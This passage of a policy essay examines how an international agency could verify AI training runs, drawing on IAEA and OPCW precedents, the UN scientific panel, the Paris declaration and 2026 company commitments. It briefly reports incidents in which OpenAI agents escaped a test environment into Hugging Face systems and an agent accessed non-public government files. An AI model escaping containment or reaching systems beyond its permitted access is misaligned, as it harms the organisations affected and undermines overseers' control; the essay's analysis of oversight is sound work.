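In April 2002, OPCW members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss the director-general, José Bustani, three years before his second term ended. The United States had pushed for his removal. The following year the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then he had a successor. An AI treaty would protect the new agency's director-general better if it allowed members to dismiss a director-general only for misconduct, and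 only after a tribunal had heard the case.

The IAEA and the OPCW both forbid staff to take instructions from outside the agency, including from their own governments, but this does not remove an inspector's worries about the next job. The OPCW limits employment to seven years, which brings in new people and reduces the risk of staff becoming too close to those they inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit also makes the agency lose experienced staff. An inspector in the sixth year may soon be applying for a job at home, and so might hesitate to accuse that country.

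Some governments reject an agency's findings even when its staff are international. In June 2026, Russia, China and Iran jointly called a report on Iran by the IAEA's director-general legally invalid, according to *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations* (Ulyanov, 2026). At the same meeting, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States praised the agency's work as "professional, independent, and impartial" (UK government). Governments outside both groups could at least read a report that none of the seven had written.

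### A state's right to refuse inspectors

States can usually object to individual inspectors, since an inspector might be a spy or come from an enemy country. But they can also use this right to exclude the most capable inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several experienced IAEA inspectors, who according to the agency made up about a third of the core group assigned to the country. Iran had the legal right to do so, and the agency could only protest.

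The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this right. The OPCW's director-general chooses each inspection team from a list. A state may object to names on the list in advance, but once it has notice of an inspection it may not remove anyone from the team. The same rule in an AI treaty would stop A from delaying a challenge inspection by rejecting one engineer after another. A could still reject the best engineers in advance, unless the treaty also limited the number of objections.

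Rules about lists don't help if a government keeps all inspectors out. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November, inspectors were visiting many of the undamaged sites again (IAEA (2025)). The IAEA then had to withdraw them, and in September 2026 its director-general reported only one inspection in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant (Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026)). Two months later he said that without access the IAEA could not conclude that Iran's nuclear material was still in peaceful use, according to the Turkish report *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*. An AI agency would need the same freedom to say publicly that a state had prevented it from checking.

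### Publishing the reasons

A government can less easily dismiss a finding as political when the agency publishes its reasons, because other experts can check them for mistakes. In its May 2025 report on Iran, the IAEA named three places where it had found evidence of undeclared nuclear material or activities, said that Iran had given no technically credible explanation, and linked the sites to a programme that lasted until the early 2000s (IAEA). When the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance that June, anyone who doubted the finding could check whether it followed from those facts.

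Publication is harder with AI because the evidence may include training code or customers' data. IAEA declarations are confidential too, and Krawec expects companies to cooperate more readily if their hardware lists stay private. In the test dispute, the agency could publish the number of chips, the days it had accounted for, the utilisation it assumed and its margin of error. Other governments could then repeat the calculation without seeing A's code. They would still have to trust the agency's account of the secret records, so a second team inside the agency could check the records before publication.

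### Keeping facts and political judgements apart

The IAEA's May 2025 report on Iran also shows how an agency can separate technical assessment from legal judgment. The Board asked for the assessment in November 2024, and the secretariat wrote it, interpreting evidence that included uranium samples. The Board then decided what the findings meant legally.

Members sometimes want the staff to do more than record what happened. In September 2026 the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, complained that the IAEA only recorded attacks on nuclear plants, and demanded that it name those responsible. Naming an attacker during a war is an accusation as well as a finding of fact. An AI agency would face similar pressure if it found that somebody had erased a cluster's logs but could not show who ordered it.

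In 2018, a majority of OPCW members voted to let the secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2020, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. No stronger penalty followed because Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, OPCW inspectors and the new authorities found large quantities of chemical weapons that Syria had never declared and that the earlier investigations, though accurate about the attacks, had not uncovered.

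### Where would the specialists come from?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At those salaries, 100 engineers would cost an agency $50 million to $300 million a year. The lower figure is more than half of the OPCW's budget. The older agencies never had to compete on this scale because nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives.

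People with ordinary technical training could do some of the agency's work, such as counting chips, installing power meters and maintaining cameras. The agency would need expensive specialists to judge whether a training log or a reported utilisation rate of 40% is plausible. A small permanent group of them could be enough if the agency could also borrow staff from national AI institutes and universities. But borrowed staff expect to return to their old employers, so the agency should not assign them to cases that involve their own governments.

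Interesting work may attract some people despite the lower pay. Wasil and colleagues quote the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which warned that a purely policing job "does not appeal to the imagination" and would be hard to fill. They suggest that an AI agency should also do constructive work. It could develop better tests and verification tools without competing with the companies it inspects.

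Hiring from those companies creates conflicts of interest. A former employee may own shares, have friends on the project or hope to go back. The agency could make new staff sell their shares and wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. Both rules would protect the findings from bias but make the job less attractive, so the agency would have to offer higher pay.

Security clearance may be an even greater obstacle, because governments grant it and an international agency can't. If country A's cluster is at a military site, A could demand a clearance that only its own citizens can get, which would in effect give it a second right to refuse inspectors. The treaty would have to specify what an uncleared inspector may see, such as the chips and power cables but not the screens.

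### When a correct finding changes nothing

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) raises doubts about copying the IAEA, pointing out that the agency cannot punish anyone and that enforcement depends on the great powers. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 although the IAEA's reports had confirmed that Iran was complying, and Iran later began to break the limits. The IAEA's findings, whether for or against a state, did not bind other states. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, no official OPCW investigation followed.

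Wasil still supports verification. He thinks agreements usually have long periods of good compliance interrupted by crises, and that an AI agreement would need to last only until researchers learn how to build advanced AI safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. This reply is reasonable if violations during a crisis are reversible, but weaker if a single secret training run could produce the system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

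*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, a critique Brundage wrote while Iran was being bombed, argues that such an agency would need access to data centres and a reputation for neutrality. Brundage thinks the IAEA largely had comparable access and a reputation for neutrality, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but there was a war anyway. The joint objection by Russia, China and Iran a year later suggests that even this degree of agreement may not last.

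He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has enriched, but it is much harder to tell whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb. An AI agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest, and A's cluster of 2,048 chips would be far down that list. The agency might also never learn that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

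The time to respond could also be much shorter. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or even seconds, though nobody knows yet. In the test dispute, A could push its declared model over the limit in about four days. Even a correct finding could arrive too late unless members had agreed beforehand how to respond.

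Brundage nevertheless favours an IAEA for AI. Most governments don't want AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so they could agree on minimum standards and let an agency check compliance. That would assure each country that its rivals were at least taking basic precautions. He thinks the supply chain for AI chips is easier to monitor than the one for nuclear material, and he hopes trusted AI auditors could eventually help with the final stage of verification. However, a country would have little reason to trust an AI auditor built by a company in a rival country.

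Both critics show that inspection can't replace political agreement, but neither argues that states would do better without inspectors. The Soviet biological programme shows that without inspectors, other governments may learn little about what a state is doing.

### Uranium, chemicals and computing

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also list ways the comparison with older agencies fails. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The older agencies have some experience with this problem, because uranium also fuels power stations and the chemical convention covers many industrial ingredients. But their inspectors can usually measure the substance in question, whereas nobody can tell how dangerous a model is by testing a sample of it.

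The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an AI agency would need a quick way to revise its procedures. Members would have to either accept rules they had not seen when they signed, or approve each revision and risk updating the rules too late.

The greatest difference is in what inspectors can still learn after a gap in monitoring. The IAEA balances its accounts of nuclear material, so a stolen kilogram shows up as a shortage, but copying a model creates no shortage because the original is still there. Inspectors can count chips as they can uranium, but they cannot count the computing the chips have done. In November 2026 the IAEA had been unable to follow Iran's most highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. If inspectors return and Iran shows them the material, they can still weigh it. Inspectors who reach A's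 cluster 18 months late will find the same 2,048 chips, with no trace of what they computed unless somebody kept a record at the time.

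## The record so far: information bodies and voluntary commitments

No state has yet let an international body rule on its training runs. Governments have agreed to a UN panel that assesses research. In 2026, some governments and most of the leading AI companies made voluntary promises about testing, audits and warnings.

### Bodies that only assess information

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (2023), Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The observatory would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of important systems, and publish an annual report, but leave regulation to governments. In the test dispute, it could publish State A's figure for its declared run and perhaps State B's objection, but it would not decide which state was right.

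The UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It considered a stronger institution but did not recommend an agency at that stage. It thought states might need one with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

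Governments took up the panel and the dialogue. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, with these rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years |
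| Selection | An open call, a list from the secretary-general, appointment by the General Assembly |
| Nationality and employer | No more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and throughout the term |
| Output | One annual summary report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus thematic briefs |
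| Secretariat | UN staff, within existing resources |
| Extra money | Voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, all made public |
| Scope | Non-military AI only |

These rules protect the members from governments fairly well. Members do not represent their countries, and the resolution gives no government a right to edit their report. The rules protect less well against companies, because members must disclose conflicts of interest but do not have to end them. AI companies may also contribute money if the contributions are public.

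The panel's future is less secure than its members' terms, because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel during a review in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. If the panel has angered many governments by then, it could lose its mandate.

Agreement on the panel ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

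### Why the panel could not settle the test dispute

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026), the panel estimated that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own models, and it called for stronger independent evaluation. The nationality rule limits the United States and China, which together have about 90% of this computing power, to at most four of the panel's 40 members.

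Estimates like these are findings of fact and can influence negotiations, but a ruling on State A's declaration would need evidence and powers the panel lacks. Under the resolution, the panel is to synthesise and analyse "existing research", and there is no research on what A's 2,048 chips did during the 30 unexplained days. The panel has no right to see A's records, visit its data centre or interview its engineers. The resolution also includes no procedure for B to submit a complaint or for A to answer one. If A said the cluster was military, the panel could not consider it.

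The panel could help indirectly with a thematic brief on how efficiently developers use their chips. Other governments could use it to judge whether B's assumption of 40% utilisation is reasonable, but it would not show A's actual utilisation.

The panel has already commented on a specific incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* quotes the panel as calling this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. Unlike A, which admits nothing, OpenAI had disclosed what its agents did, so the panel could weigh the incident's importance.

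Any attempt to judge A would also draw attention to the members' public views. The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed an open letter in October 2026 calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI. Experts on AI risk usually have opinions about what to do about it, and the resolution does not require them to keep quiet. A government that disliked a finding could still cite the letter as evidence of bias.

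### Would state approval have made the panel stronger?

Four months before the resolution, a paper from an Oxford research group, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), suggested combining independent experts with a political council to give governments a formal role. Trager is also the lead author of the earlier proposal to certify national regulators, which was influenced by Lall's research on independent secretariats.

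The General Assembly would elect the council's 40 member states for three-year terms. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. Four working groups would report every six months, and the committee would combine their reports into an annual report for the council to approve. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, because companies often know the most about new models.

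The council would aim for consensus but could approve the report by a two-thirds majority. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote. To change the experts' wording, a state would need two-thirds of the votes, or 27 of 40 if every member voted. The IPCC relies on consensus, which Morse and colleagues consider too slow for AI.

If such a council received a technical finding on the test dispute, A could record its objection but would need 26 other states to join it in rewriting the text. That is much better for B than a council where A has a veto. The approval vote is a weaker point, because if the final report also needs 27 votes, 14 states could withhold approval of a report they could not amend. The council would also choose the experts, so governments could exclude a likely critic before drafting began.

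The proposal reduces the danger by letting working groups publish their reports as preliminary drafts before the annual report goes to the council, so readers can compare the experts' draft with the version that governments approved. An agency could publish its inspectors' findings in the same way, after removing secrets.

Morse and colleagues argue that governments pay more attention to a report they have approved. This is plausible for policy advice, since states have to carry it out. It is less persuasive for a disputed measurement, where the accused state's approval adds little and its influence may do harm. The General Assembly's simpler panel is therefore the better model for protecting factual findings, though neither version would have enough access to establish what A did. The Oxford ban on current industry ties would be worth adding for anyone who rules on companies.

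### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

The strongest access that outsiders gained in 2026 came from companies, which can grant it without waiting for a treaty. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. The first was to place third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

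An evaluator who worked at A's data centre during the 30 days might know more about the dispute than any later inspector. But a company's promise to admit evaluators gives B no right to question them or read their notes. The company can also withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. And if A's government runs the cluster itself, private companies' promises do not cover it.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as voluntary commitments on controls and audits. An executive order signed the same day directs US agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's name does not refer only to systems far more capable than people.

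The signatories and the US government agreed on dates in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

- set up, by 31 December 2026, a team of their own and appoint an outside auditor to check how safe their models are;
- announce by the same date a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways;
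- have minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027;
- aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by that date.

The auditor could find that a company's controls do not work, which would be a technical ruling of a kind. This would be important because several of the incidents in 2026 involved models getting into systems they were not supposed to reach. However, the company hires the auditor, the committee that reviews compliance belongs to the company's board, and foreign governments have no part in the process. The published dates also concern safety controls, so an auditor might have no reason to add up the FLOP used in a training run.

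The accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. An American court might ask why a company had no outside auditor when its competitors did. That would help someone the company had harmed, but not B.

Two weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries said in an open letter that voluntary promises were insufficient. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The register would be an information service, but deciding whether a particular laboratory met the standards would require a stronger body.

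### The Paris declaration and the safety institutes

Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, according to the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording gives a company wide discretion to decide that an evaluation is not appropriate.

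The signatories also promise to develop common methods of evaluation and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They see a role for the network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in making results easier to compare. This is useful groundwork for an agency, because if two institutes test the same model in the same way, other experts can find out why their results differ. But the network has no power to overrule a member or order a company to stop. It would have those powers under the conditional treaty that would give the institutes power over training runs.

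The declaration is firmer on governments' oversight of their own companies. Signatories commit to compliance, supervised by national authorities, with standards that those authorities set or recognise. Governments will also offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew what A's chips had been used for could report it through one of these channels, but in A the report would go to A's own officials.

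Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. The French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, signed the declaration but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her remark is consistent with the text, in which the signatories accepted shared methods but no common body to make rulings.

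### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China did not sign in Paris, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. They had already agreed in September to hold their own dialogue. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical. Both governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

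In November Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither measure gives an outside body a decision to make. If A were China and B the United States, B could use the channel to ask about the 30 days, and A could answer however it liked.

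If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning through the channel might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. The United States would have to tell the truth about its own failure, but it would have a good reason to, whereas a state hiding an illegal training run has a reason to conceal the truth.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi spoke more generally about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to check compliance. Bessent added that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the two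 countries are still competing over hardware while they cooperate on risk.

The two countries that would form the council under MIRI's coalition draft are now at least talking about the same subject. They have not gone beyond collecting information, the weakest of the four levels of power, and each decides for itself what to share.

### Which governments want an agency?

Norway and Finland made the clearest proposal by governments on 21 September 2026, when they launched an appeal to companies, governments and UN members. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews'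 *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The comparison to the IAEA implies more power than the text of the call does. An institution that enables verification might only supply equipment and methods to national inspectors, and convening states is only the first step in a dispute. But before states could meet, somebody would have to determine that a model had crossed the threshold, which would be a technical ruling that triggers the meeting. The call does not specify who would make that ruling or what the thresholds would be.

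The first lists of signatures for the call and the Paris declaration overlap less than one might expect:

| Governments | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and 11 other countries; the European Commission | Yes | No |
| France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | No | Yes |
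| The United States, China, India, Russia | No | No |

Both texts were open to later signatures. The Paris declaration had the broader coalition of Britain, France, Japan and major AI companies, but it is weaker than the September call. It mentions the call as earlier work but does not repeat its proposal for an institution. Its signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting.

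Most of the countries that signed the September call would have little to fear from an inspector. The UN panel's figures leave about 10% of leading AI computing power for all countries other than the United States and China. For Latvia or Kenya, an agency would mainly inspect other countries, and might give them test results that they cannot produce themselves. Their support is evidence that they want rulings, but much weaker evidence that they would accept rulings about themselves.

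The United States has consistently opposed UN authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Five months later it voted against the panel's members. The accord and the dialogue with China show that the United States will accept commitments if it negotiates them directly and no outside body can enforce them.

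In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He presented the organization as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, neither of which would require China to admit inspectors. China also voted for the members of the UN panel. It appears more willing than the United States to use international institutions, but that does not show it would accept a finding against itself.

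Russia's position on an AI agency is harder to establish. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was "practically impossible". He cited the secrecy of advanced work and the huge number of users. This was an expert's opinion, not a statement of policy. His argument is strong against a ban on all dangerous uses of AI, but it is too sweeping for large training runs, because inspectors can already count the chips in a data centre.

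Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the September call, but in October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI. The two positions are compatible if an agency is meant for countries without such a law. Australia, which also signed the call, plans a national AI authority, according to Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása" is az úttörő országban* (2026).

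Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during the country's G20 presidency in 2027, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek common understandings before the Assembly reviews the panel's future. Supporters of an agency could present a text at these meetings, but the meetings don't commit any government to sign it.

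### If a crisis changes their minds

The promises of autumn 2026 followed several alarming incidents. OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face in July, and in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics site. Within about four months of the first incident, there were two international declarations, an accord with companies and a channel between Washington and Beijing, but no state had given up the right to judge its own conduct.

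However, these incidents caused limited harm. An Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Governments might accept much more after an AI system killed people or shut down a country's hospitals, and what they signed in 2026 is no guide to how much more.

IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former chief of staff at the OECD, argues that states can create institutions quickly when they have to. One example is the International Energy Agency (IEA), which governments founded in November 1974, about a year after the Arab oil embargo began. Under its founding agreement, a technical ruling by the secretariat that members' oil supplies have fallen by 7% or more triggers emergency measures unless the governing board votes to stop them. An AI agency could use a similar rule to start inspections.

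But the IEA's founders were oil importers with a common problem, and the exporters behind the embargo were not members. The secretariat had to measure a shortage and did not have to decide whether a member was lying. An AI treaty would need to include the countries most likely to be accused of lying.

Weapons inspections are a closer comparison, and their record is mixed. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's members took until 1997 to agree on stronger inspection rules, which each state could accept or decline. The Soviet biological weapons programme was exposed at about the same time, but this led only to the verification talks that ended with the American rejection in 2001.

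The kind of crisis would probably matter as much as its size. An accident with an AI system that nobody controlled could convince the United States and China that they face the same danger. But if one believed the other had caused the disaster with a secret training run, the accused government might see inspectors as part of a campaign against it. It would then have the strongest reason to refuse inspection when other states most wanted a ruling.

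A treaty signed in a hurry can also lose members later. The IPS Journal article notes that the OECD agreed on a global minimum corporate tax in 2021, and that the deal unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States. An AI agency founded after a disaster would face the same risk once a member's new government no longer shared the fear that led countries to create it.
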